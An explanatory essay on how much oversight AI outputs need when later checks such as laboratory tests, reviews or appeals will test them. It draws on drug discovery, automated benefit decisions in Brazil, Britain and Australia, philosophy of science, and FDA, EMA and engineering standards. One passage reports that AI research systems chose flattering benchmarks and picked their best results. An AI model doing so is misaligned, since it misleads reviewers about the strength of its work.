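# How much assurance an AI output needs when later checks will test it

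## Provisional outputs, final decisions and the checks between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems propose drugs, report suspected software flaws, write proofs and refuse pensions. Some of these outputs are hypotheses that a laboratory, a reviewer or checking software will test before anyone acts on them. Others are final decisions as soon as the system issues them. The people who oversee such systems have limited time, and they may want to spend less of it on the hypotheses because they expect the tests to find the mistakes. How much less time they can spend, if any, depends at least as heavily on the tests as on the AI.

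### A molecule and a refusal

Antibiotic research offers a clear example of AI output that is tested before anyone relies on it. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to score how likely a new molecule was to stop the growth of *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhoea, or *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections. The training data were laboratory results for roughly 39,000 compounds per bacterium. Generative algorithms then designed more than 36 million new molecules with predicted antibacterial activity. Software filters removed candidates that looked toxic to human cells, hard to make or too similar to known antibiotics. The team chose 24 of the remaining molecules for chemists to synthesise. Seven showed antibacterial activity in the laboratory, and two of those reduced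 infections in mice.

So 17 of the 24 carefully chosen candidates (71%) failed. The team spent some time and money on them, but no patient took any of them. The two that worked in mice would still have to pass trials in people before a doctor could prescribe them.

At the other extreme, Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) uses machine learning to sort pending benefit claims and pick out those that software can decide alone, by preset rules. INSS's internal audit, *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), describes a survivor's pension claim that a legal representative made for an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The online form's questions about disability and relation to the dead person were addressed to "you", and the representative answered about themselves, as the wording implied they should. The software refused the claim because of those answers,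 although the claimant's details and the attached documents showed a child of 11. In the first half of 2025 the software decided 543,419 claims across the six types of benefit that the auditors examined, and refused 280,231 of them.

Imenes (2025) quotes Aroldo Cedraz, the minister who led a review of INSS at Brazil's federal audit court, warning that wrong refusals can endanger the subsistence of claimants and their dependants. Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency, reports that the court found 10.94% of automatic refusals wrong between January and May 2024, compared with 13.2% of the refusals that staff made by hand in 2023. By that count, automatic refusals were wrong about one time in nine, far less often than the shortlisted molecules, which were wrong about seven times in ten. The refusals still need closer monitoring because a family can lose its income before anyone reviews the decision.

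### The terms

A *provisional output* is an AI output that somebody will test before anyone relies on it, such as a candidate drug. A *final decision* takes effect without a further test, as the child's refusal did. A *later check* is any test of an output, by people or machines, before or soon after anyone relies on it. Examples include laboratory assays, clinical trials, a reviewer's reading and a proof checker's run. *Assurance* is the evidence and oversight that somebody demands of an AI system or its output before passing the output on. *Credit* for a later check is the reduction in assurance that a regulator or manager allows because the check exists.

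The *error rate*, p, is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of wrong outputs that a check lets through. It is easy to lose track of what each rate is a share of. Imenes adds the error rates for automatic refusals (10.94%) and manual refusals (13.2%) to get 24.14%, but the two rates describe separate sets of claims, so the combined error rate must lie between them. INSS told Folhapress that about 92% of its decisions are right, which is compatible with the court's figures because INSS was counting all decisions and the court was counting refusals.

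Most outputs fall between the molecule and the refusal. INSS's software can request more documents or send the file to an official, and neither step settles the claim. It can also grant a pension, which does settle the claim, but a claimant who thinks the amount is too low can ask for a revision. In one case the auditors found, the revision raised a monthly pension from R$3,096 to R$3,333. Even a refusal can be challenged. Folhapress reports that, in the audit court's sample, 27% of refused claims succeeded on review, 13% in court and 37% when the person applied again. These shares add up to 77%, so they presumably describe the refusals that proved wrong. The claimant has to start each of these checks and goes without the money in the meantime.

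In a British case, an output moved along this range while the underlying data stayed much the same. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used airline passenger records to flag people who might have moved abroad while still drawing Child Benefit. No source describes the matching as AI, and HMRC says its staff took every decision to suspend a payment. The Home Office, which supplied the records, had warned that they could only be a starting point for enquiries. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff in a 2024 pilot first checked payroll records for signs of a current British job, and dropped 12% of the flagged cases before contacting anyone. For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC suspended payments first and moved the payroll check to the end of the process.

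Of the 23,794 claimants whose payments stopped, 59% (about 14,000) proved eligible and 38% did not, with the rest still open in April 2026. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a summary of the investigation, puts the number of eligible claimants at over 8,000, which seems to leave out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the payroll check. When HMRC began again in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any money, so a flag that had worked almost as a final decision in the autumn became provisional again.

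### A model of the loss

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs is wrong and every output goes to a check. Testing a wrong output costs k, in money or in harm, whatever the verdict. In a share m of these cases the check misses the error, somebody relies on the output, and harm H follows. Then:

expected loss per output = p(mH + k)

H and k must use the same unit, whether that is pounds, weeks without income or a cruder measure. Suppose the error rate p is 0.2, the miss rate is 0.1, the harm H is 100, and testing each wrong output adds a loss k of 1. Missed errors make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of all outputs and account for 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of loss. Testing the wrong outputs adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for a total of 2.2. With no check, every wrong output does its full harm and the loss is pH = 0.2 × 100 = 20.

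The gap between 2.2 and 20 is the whole attraction of giving credit for a later check. To reach 2.2 by improving the AI alone, its developers would have to cut the error rate from 20% to 2.2%. Or look at it from the other side: a system that was wrong every single time would lose 11 units per output behind this check, which is still less than the unchecked system loses by being wrong one time in five. That sounds absurd, but it is roughly the position of a drug-discovery team that can live with 71% duds. (Philosophers of science have a related distinction, between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it.)

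In the model, the check is worth having whenever k is smaller than (1 − m)H, which here means under 90. For many checks, k is well below that. Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) reports that INSS's app instantly refused a retirement claim from Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker, because the system had identified her as a man. An official with the file open could have caught the error in a minute or two.

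The formula omits any expense or loss from correct outputs. But testing a good molecule in a laboratory costs as much as testing a bad one, and checks sometimes reject correct outputs. Where either the testing cost or the loss from false rejections is large, the formula must include it. When checks run in sequence, their miss rates multiply only if the checks are independent, meaning that a check is no more likely to miss an error because an earlier one missed it.

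What determines m? For checks that work by observation, such as a drug trial, a good part of the answer is the number of observations. If each observation has a chance q of showing some event, it has a chance 1 − q of not showing it, and n independent observations all fail to show it with probability (1 − q)^n. So:

chance of at least one event in n observations = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Krishnan and colleagues' early results give a hopeful use for this. Before generating anything new they tested 66 existing molecules against the gonorrhoea bacterium, and seven of them, or 10.6%, stopped its growth. If 24 fresh candidates each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.894^24, or about 93%. (Candidates built around the same chemical fragment tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would probably be lower.)

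By the same arithmetic, a small trial offers little protection against a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000 and a trial gives it to 100 people. The chance that the trial shows even one reaction is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The trial's miss rate for that error is therefore at least 0.9, and higher if the doctors put a single reaction down to chance.

### What the model takes for granted

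The figure of 2.2 holds only if somebody knows m, every output goes through the check, the check comes before the harm, and m stays the same as the number of outputs grows. Public benefit systems have broken all of these conditions. Not all of those systems use AI, but the same arithmetic applies.

A miss rate is hard to know because an error that gets past a check doesn't appear in the check's own records. To measure it, somebody has to use a better test on a sample of what the check passed. INSS did little of this. Its auditors found only one performance indicator for the automated routine, the share of claims that software decided, with a target of 55% by the end of 2025. INSS had set up a pilot programme in March 2025 to examine whether automatic decisions were correct, but the auditors had seen no results from it by the time they finished their tests. Guessing m is risky because the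 loss is sensitive to it. If the check in the worked example actually misses half of all errors, the loss is 10.2 instead of 2.2.

In Australia, legislation passed in 2022 required a human decision-maker to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before altering income support. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that the government's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which penalises people who miss interviews or job applications, automatically cut off 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. No human reviewed these cases, so how often reviewers miss errors made no difference to the outcome. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* records a November 2024 briefing from department staff about possibly unlawful cancellations, four months after that period ended.

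Partial coverage also raises the loss, though by less. If only half of the outputs in the worked example go through the check, the loss rises to 11.1, about five times the original figure. Appeals and fresh claims are partial checks because they cover only the people who make them. In the INSS auditors' sample of 261 refused claims, 78 claimants had applied again.

When HMRC wrongly suspended Child Benefit, the harm came before the check. The benefit for a first child is £27.05 a week at the 2026-27 rate, so an eight-week suspension withholds over £200 from a family that may need it that month. The check found errors and HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but families had gone without the money until then. In the model, this harm belongs in k, because it falls on every wrong output that the check examines, not just the few it misses. If half of the harm in the worked example, 50 units,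 occurs while people wait for the check, the loss becomes 0.2 × (0.1 × 50 + 51) = 11.2, even though the check is just as accurate as before.

Growth in volume can change the check. HMRC's pilot opened 3,656 enquiries between March and December 2024, and its rollout opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October 2025. HMRC had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. Reading payroll records takes some judgement (a company director on a British payroll may well live abroad), and HMRC thought the task too complicated for the temporary workers to do at the start of each case. According to the National Audit Office, that was the main reason HMRC moved the check from the start. HMRC made the change at a working level, without formally assessing the risk to claimants. When it restarted enquiries in March 2026, with the payroll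 check back at the start and a quality check on every case, it opened 50 a week.

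## The argument for lighter scrutiny of hypotheses

Krishnan and colleagues could accept a shortlist on which most molecules failed because they intended to test it rather than believe it. Philosophers of science have held a general version of this idea since the 1930s, and several have recently applied it to AI.

### Kekulé's dream

August Kekulé, a nineteenth-century German chemist, said that the idea of a ring-shaped benzene molecule came to him in a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the ring because of the evidence for it, which would be just as good if he had thought of the idea some other way.

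Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, introduced the usual terms for distinguishing how people arrive at ideas from how they support them. The *context of discovery* is the thinking that actually led someone to an idea, however muddled. The *context of justification* is the reasoning and evidence for the idea, set out as a scientist would present them to others. Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in 1934. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper holds that there is no logical method for having new ideas, and leaves the question of how they occur to people to psychologists. He also requires every new idea to be tested systematically before anyone takes it seriously.

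Both philosophers were separating their own work from that of psychologists, not deciding how closely to supervise a source of ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers do not usually treat the two contexts as successive stages, since people often develop an idea and assess it at the same time. A policy of lighter oversight for untested ideas, however, needs separate stages for developing and testing them. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes such a policy for AI systems that carry out research. They may "explore freely" during discovery, and human evaluation should intensify when somebody is about to assert a claim.

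### Knots and aftershocks

In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede argued that the distinction between generating a hypothesis and justifying it removes much of the worry about opaque neural networks. A network is *opaque* in this sense if people can inspect every number inside it and still can't say what rule takes it from input to output. For Duede, this matters chiefly when somebody treats the output as a finding or rests a high-stakes decision on it, because the reasons behind the output then need examining and nobody can examine them. If the output only points researchers towards a promising hypothesis, the justification comes from elsewhere, and a good track record is enough to make the network's suggestions worth pursuing.

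One of Duede's two cases comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe knots by *invariants*, properties that are the same for all equivalent knots. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and mathematicians suspected a connection between the two kinds but did not know what it was. A team that included researchers from Google DeepMind supposed that some function links a knot's geometric invariants to an algebraic one, the signature. They built a dataset of knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time, which was good evidence that a connection existed.

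The team then measured how much each input contributed to the network's accuracy. The three that stood out were the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ. The mathematicians used these to define a new property, the natural slope, equal to the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They constructed knots that were counterexamples to the first version of the conjecture, amended it, and proved the amended version. The proof does not depend on the network, so if the network's results had been misleading, the mathematicians would have lost some time and found no theorem.

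A critic might say that measuring the inputs' influence was a way of interpreting the network, so the network wasn't opaque. Duede answers that the inputs were visible from the start, and that testing combinations of them one by one would have identified the same three, though more slowly.

Duede's other case, about predicting where aftershocks occur, has no such step. Scientists divided the planet into small tiles and trained a network to predict, from data about the main earthquake, which tiles would have an aftershock. The network scored 0.85 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random tile that had an aftershock above a random tile that did not. The best existing theory scored 0.583, and guessing scores 0.5. Near the main earthquake, the network's probabilities had little correlation with the theory's, so the scientists searched known physical quantities for any that matched the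 network's probabilities better. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in those probabilities. Duede thinks the revised theory is justified by its fit with physical principles and its own predictive success, whether or not the network represents stress in any form.

The argument applies less clearly to the aftershock case than to the knot case. A valid proof shows that a knot theorem is true, whatever suggested it. But the scientists chose the three stress quantities because they matched the network's output. If the network had learned some quirk of the earthquake records, those quantities might reproduce it, and a test on the same records would not expose it. A geophysicist therefore has to know which earthquakes the network trained on to design a good test of the revised theory.

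### Mizrahi's rule

In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi turns the distinction into a rule that scientists should use a black-box AI system to generate ideas but never to test or justify them. The rule is stricter than Duede's argument needs. It would bar an opaque AI system from serving as a later check, however well it performed.

Mizrahi argues that science depends on full disclosure of methods, and because nobody can disclose how a black box produced its output, that output cannot justify anything. Mizrahi also appeals to the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's example is a person who rejects the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish. Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach had dismissals of this kind in mind when he separated the two contexts. In the same way, "the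 computer said so" is no reason to accept or reject a hypothesis. Mizrahi concedes that an idea's origin can sometimes bear on its truth, in which case scientists should assess the origin as part of the justification. Dreams turn out to be an unreliable method when assessed this way.

The point about origins seems right. The argument from disclosure would rule out too much, because people can establish that something works without knowing how. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophical paper on protein prediction, gives the example of paracetamol, which scientists know reduces fever even if nobody knows exactly how. Somebody who wants to use an opaque system as a check can estimate its miss rate by running it on cases with known answers and counting the errors it lets through. In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2025) defends the similar view that a reliable process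 can justify a belief even when nobody can see inside it. As Rathkopf also stresses, past accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of case, so the test cases have to be like those the system will be used on. Where nobody has done this testing, Mizrahi's ban is a sensible default.

### The price of trying an idea

Testing an idea takes more effort than having one, so the philosopher Larry Laudan put a *context of pursuit* between discovery and justification, where the question is whether an idea deserves further work, not whether it is true. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat pursuit as an economic choice in which scientists weigh what they might learn from an idea against the resources needed to investigate it. They quote the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained of an overwhelming flood of hypotheses and found verification "so very costly in time,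 energy, and money".

This is an objection to lighter scrutiny because a source's error rate matters even when the test is perfect. Suppose each test costs c and passes every correct idea and no others. Then:

average cost of finding one correct idea = c/(1 − p)

The antibiotic team had an error rate of 71%, so it tested about 3.4 molecules for each success. It would have needed to test 20 at an error rate of 95%, and 100 at 99%.

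Screening ideas before testing them would help if people could tell which were good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, checked how well experts can do this. They randomly assigned research ideas about language models to 43 experienced researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Reviewers who did not know the source scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards, from 1 to 10:

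| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before the work | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Overall score after the work | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Expected effectiveness before | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness after | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ones. This shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that those ideas were worse, because the final gap between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. At the study's rates of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, trying one AI idea cost about $2,500 in pay alone. The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current systems may do much better. Still, scores before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly correlated in most comparisons, which suggests that experts are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed.

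Defenders of lighter scrutiny can reply that the standards for deciding which ideas to pursue should be low. As Duerr and Fischer say, scientists choose what to work on using analogies and rules of thumb that they would never accept as proof, and if they demanded more, their field would lose its unconventional ideas. This reply is persuasive about how much evidence a single idea needs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a system that produces thousands of ideas deserves a laboratory's time. To decide that, they need somebody to compile the system's track record.

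### When predictions become evidence

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, has predicted more than 200 million structures. The main public archive of structures, most of them determined by experiment, held about 170,000 in 2020. Mizrahi names AlphaFold as a black box that belongs in the context of discovery, but biologists have not limited it to that role. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most scientists who use a predicted structure take it at face value. A drug-discovery team may give the structure to software that designs molecules to fit it and then test the molecules in a laboratory, but nobody in this process sets out to test the structure itself.

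The laboratory work offers some indirect protection, since a molecule designed for the wrong shape will probably fail. But the team may blame the molecule and leave the faulty structure in the database for the next team.

AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, sometimes predicts a well-defined shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Mo cites a study of 74 structures from a family of cell receptors called GPCRs, in which AlphaFold 3 got the overall architecture right but often misplaced the ligand, the molecule that binds to the receptor. The ligand's position may be the most important part for someone designing a drug.

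*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* rejects the view that AlphaFold's predicted structures are mere hypotheses, because scientists put predicted and experimentally determined structures to the same practical use. The paper defends this practice by arguing that AlphaFold is reliable enough for its predictions to be scientific knowledge, much as astronomers predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had observed it. But it also holds that an untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it derives from a principle that is itself known to science. Since no human knows the principle AlphaFold uses, if it uses one, the paper concludes that science can know things that no human can access. This conclusion is hard to accept, and the Neptune case differs because the astronomers could show each other their calculations.

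Rathkopf argues more modestly that we should judge the whole workflow, not just the network that generates structures. AlphaFold 3 produces many candidate structures for each protein. A ranking step marks down candidates with physical faults, such as overlapping atoms, and each part of the top-ranked structure carries a confidence score. When the developers tested the scores on proteins that the network had not trained on, low scores did pick out the shapeless regions. They could build these safeguards because biologists already knew a good deal about how proteins behave. Rathkopf warns that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow of this kind in a younger science.

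This is a good reason to rely on many AlphaFold structures, but it doesn't support lighter scrutiny, because the safeguards are themselves scrutiny of the source. Duede could fairly add that a structure people rely on is no longer in the context of discovery, so the original argument never covered it. But this shift can happen without anyone deciding that it should, as when one laboratory treats a structure as a lead and another treats the same database file as a fact.

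### If no sound test follows

The knots were a favourable example because a proof settled the question. Mo points out that many fields have no equivalent of a proof. Even where a test exists, its value can depend on how the idea came about. Mo describes an evaluation of two AI systems that run experiments and write papers. The evaluators found that the systems could choose flattering benchmarks, or pick their best results after seeing them all. Readers could easily miss this in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the systems' logs and code to detect it.

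Suppose a system tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the paper reports only the one that passed, the result will look sound to a reviewer. The reviewer needs to know about the other 19 tests to judge it correctly, but those tests are part of the context of discovery, which everyone was supposed to be able to ignore.

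Defenders can answer that they never asked anyone to believe an untested idea. Popper insisted on tests, and Mizrahi wants them to be established and transparent. Mo wants software to record everything a research system does, so reviewers can trace a claim back through the experiments behind it. These conditions would deal with much of the problem, but they require somebody to keep the records, read at least a sample of them, and confirm that a proper test is coming before giving any credit for it.

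### From one idea to a thousand

The claim about Kekulé still holds: the source of an idea does not settle whether the idea is true. But this does not mean that the source needs no oversight. When a source produces thousands of ideas, its error rate affects how far anyone should trust the ones that pass a test.

Suppose a check passes every correct output and misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, then out of 1,000 outputs the check passes 800 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so 2.4% of what it passes is wrong. If the system is wrong 90% of the time, the same check passes 100 correct outputs and 90 wrong ones, so 47% of what it passes is wrong. Mizrahi's concession applies here because the origin of these outputs bears on their truth. The justification therefore has to include the system's error rate, which somebody has to measure.

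## How regulators and engineering standards give credit for a later check

Medicines regulators and the standards for car and aircraft software all let a company prove less about a system when another check should catch its mistakes. They vary widely in how much they require the company to prove about that check.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI used in drug discovery. The agency gives no reason, but the obvious one is that every candidate drug still has to get through laboratory studies and clinical trials, and the guidance does cover AI used in those. The guidance also excludes AI used for a company's internal work,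 such as drafting a submission, provided that this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

For everything else the FDA proposes seven steps. The company first states the question that the AI will help to answer. It then describes the *context of use*, meaning the AI's role and any other evidence that bears on the same question. In the third step it rates the *model risk*, which combines two factors:

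- *Model influence* is how much the AI's output contributes to the decision relative to other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be.

In the remaining steps, the company plans, runs and documents its tests of the model, then decides whether the model is good enough for the job. The rating determines how much work this involves. The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models and their data. For high-risk models, it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance targets.

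The FDA took these concepts from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The same neural network could have high model risk in one company's process and low model risk in another's, depending on what other evidence each company collects. A later check can lower the risk rating only by reducing the model's influence, because the FDA tells companies to judge the consequence of a wrong decision regardless of how they use the model.

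### Who goes home after a dose

The FDA works through two hypothetical cases. In one, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In its earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, then send low-risk participants home and monitor them as outpatients. The decision to send someone home would depend only on the model, so the model's influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction somewhere they might not get proper treatment, so the consequence is also high, and so is the overall rating.

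The hospital stay was a later check. While everyone stayed, a wrong prediction would have done little harm, because staff would have seen the reaction and treated it. The company proposes to remove that check for the people the model classifies as safe. If the company sent 500 people home and the model was wrong about one in 250, two people would have the reaction outside hospital.

The company could instead run the model during one more trial in which everyone stayed for the full 24 hours. The predictions would then be provisional outputs, and the company could count how many people rated low-risk had the reaction.

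### Twenty vials from a batch

In the other case, a manufacturer wants to use an AI-based camera system to check the fill level of every multi-dose vial of an injectable drug. The wrong volume can lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the FDA rates the camera system's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

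The guidance does not specify a sample size. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials drawn at random from a large batch, and the measurement never errs. If 1% of the vials are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If 10% are faulty, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. So the sample will usually reveal that a filling machine has gone badly wrong, but it will usually miss a small, steady fault. For a 95% chance of finding a faulty vial, the manufacturer would need to measure 29 vials if 10% are faulty and 299 if 1% are.

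Those figures concern the batch as a whole. If the batch holds 10,000 vials, the manufacturer measures 20 of them, and the other 9,980 are not measured after the camera system has looked at them. The system's influence is arguably low when the question is whether the batch is properly filled, but high when the question is whether a particular vial is. The FDA's question of interest, whether vials of the drug meet the volume specification, could mean either.

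The medium rating is easier to defend over a run of batches. Suppose the camera system breaks and passes every vial, and 1% of vials are faulty. On average, the manufacturer will find a faulty vial in its samples after five or six batches. It has a 98% chance of finding one by the twentieth, though some of the earlier batches may be in hospitals by then. The camera is also an extra check on the filling machine, which supports the rating. If the manufacturer would have measured its samples anyway, a broken camera leaves patients no worse off than having no camera, unless the manufacturer relaxed some other control because it had the camera.

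None of this is settled policy. The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes the 2025 document as a draft, and *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, the agency's list of drug guidances issued in 2026, contained no final version as of 20 October. Even a final version would be a recommendation, which companies could depart from. More detailed advice on cases like the vials may follow. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drafts that the FDA's drug centre planned for the year, includes one on AI and quality in pharmaceutical manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the centre later added a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Neither was on the list of issued guidances as of 20 October.

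### When poor performance stops being the developer's problem

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, includes drug discovery in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). According to the paper, AI in discovery can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance "only affects the developer". The antibiotic team's 17 failed molecules meet this condition because the team itself paid to test them.

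The condition no longer holds once the results become part of the evidence a company presents for regulatory review. The EMA then expects the company to follow its principles for non-clinical development (laboratory and animal studies). The company should also review its models and datasets for bias, including bias against people with less common genotypes.

If one of the antibiotic project's toxicity filters wrongly rejected a molecule, the team lost a candidate. But if the team later cited the filter's prediction to a regulator as a reason to skip an animal study, the prediction would become evidence about safety, and the study that might have exposed a mistake would not take place. The FDA's exclusion would presumably not cover this use, since the agency's draft lists reducing the number of animal studies among the uses of AI that produce evidence for regulators.

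The drug industry draws a stronger conclusion from the condition than the EMA does. EFPIA's *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle*, from the European pharmaceutical companies' federation, quotes it to support the view that AI with no effect on regulatory decisions, or on a medicine's balance of benefits and risks, is outside the EMA's remit. The EMA claims only that AI in discovery *can* have low impact, and its web page *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* describes the paper as covering every step from discovery onwards. While the condition holds, the two positions may have much the same effect in practice. Their effects could differ when it is unclear whether the condition still holds, because a regulator would find it hard to ask about AI outside its remit.

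After discovery, the EMA asks for more assurance when fewer tests remain. It regards AI analysis of early clinical trial data as often low risk, except for uses that can directly harm participants, such as choosing doses. Later trials will usually test what the early analysis suggested. But if a company plans only a small programme of trials, the early data may weigh heavily in the regulator's decision, and the EMA warns that its requirements may increase.

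The strictest rules apply to *pivotal trials*, the late trials that provide the main evidence for approval. The company must freeze and document its models and data-processing steps before anyone learns which participants received which treatment. The models may not keep learning during the trial. If the company makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the EMA no longer accepts the analysis as confirmation that the drug works. If a model affects the trial's main outcome, the company should first show that it works on newly collected data from a setting like the one where it will be used. An AI system gets no credit for later checks here because the pivotal trial is itself the later check that allowed lighter rules for drug discovery.

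The two agencies have since agreed on ten general principles, which they published on 14 January 2026 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). In the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), the second principle calls for validation and oversight in proportion to what the FDA calls the context of use and the model risk. The eighth calls for assessment of the complete system, including how people and AI work together. For the vials, that would presumably mean studying the camera together with the sampling and the staff who act on both. The ninth adds scheduled monitoring, because a model's performance can decline as its data change. Each principle is only about a sentence or two long, and none covers how much credit a given check should earn. The phases they name do not include drug discovery.

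### The person in the storeroom

The FDA's final guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) ties credit directly to a human check. It applies to software, including AI tools, that companies use to make medical devices or manage their quality. Software poses a *high process risk* if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably makes a device unsafe. For high-risk software, a company should match its assurance work to the harm a patient could suffer. For other software, it need only consider the risk to the production process, which generally means collecting less evidence.

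In one FDA example, a factory's planning software automatically orders materials and delivers them to the production line. If it fails, the wrong materials may arrive, but a qualified person checks all materials before use and should reject the wrong ones, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In a second example, similar software performs the same tasks and also checks the materials itself. No qualified person checks them before use, so the rating rises to high. This manufacturer has more evidence for its software than the first did, including earlier assurance work on its barcode scanners and the data that identify materials, because these now replace the person's check.

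In a third example, software delivers finished products to the people who use them. A mix-up could send a patient the wrong device, and the FDA describes no check before it arrives, so this risk is also high.

The weakness in the restocking example is that the FDA says a qualified person "should" notice the wrong material, but does not ask how often this happens. Suppose the software delivers the wrong material once in every 1,000 deliveries. If the person misses 5% of these errors, one delivery in 20,000 puts the wrong material into production. If the labels look alike and the person misses half of the errors, it is one in 2,000. The example would count as intermediate risk in both cases. Some AI and data protection laws also make exemptions for outputs that a person reviews.

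The guidance is stricter about partial checks. It lists, among generally high-risk functions, software that decides whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review". A device factory that inspected every unit by camera and had staff measure 20 per batch might well fit that description, even though the vial manufacturer, with much the same arrangement, gets a medium rating. The two guidances rate different things for different products, so the ratings don't strictly contradict each other, but a company that makes both drugs and devices could reasonably find the difference odd.

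### Brakes and code generators

Car and aircraft engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for much longer. They use software tools to write and test other software, and a faulty tool can put an error into a braking system or miss one already there. They can put effort into proving that the tool is sound or into checking its output.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a table for making this choice. *Tool impact* (TI) is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could not introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car, or fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. *Tool error detection* (TD) expresses how confident the company is that its process will prevent the malfunction or detect the resulting error. The two ratings together give a *tool confidence level* (TCL):

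| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: cannot affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: can affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the company needs more confidence in the tool, not that it has more. At TCL2 and TCL3, but not at TCL1, the company must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is fit for its purpose. The standard recommends different methods depending on how dangerous a failure of the car's function would be. Where a failure would be most dangerous, it favours testing the tool directly, or using one whose makers followed a safety standard, over relying on the tool's good record in earlier projects.

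For example, a program that turns an engineer's design into code for the brakes can introduce an error, so it is TI2. If the company reviews and tests the code thoroughly enough to be highly confident of finding such errors, detection is TD1 and the tool needs no qualification. If the company would find an error only by chance, detection is TD3 and the tool is TCL3. By the same logic, a company could use an unqualified AI system to write braking software if it could justify the TD1 rating.

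So ISO 26262 can give full credit for a later check even where an error could kill someone, whereas the FDA's vial system was still rated medium because the decision consequence was high. ISO 26262 accounts for the consequence in its requirements for the check instead of in the tool's rating. It sets out how companies must verify safety-related software and requires more rigorous verification as the danger rises.

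### What aircraft tools must prove

The aviation standard DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, starts from a similar rule. A company must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires, unless someone verifies the tool's output as the standard specifies. A code generator needs no qualification if engineers review and test its code just as they would a colleague's. If the company wants to skip some of that work, it has to show that the generator is reliable.

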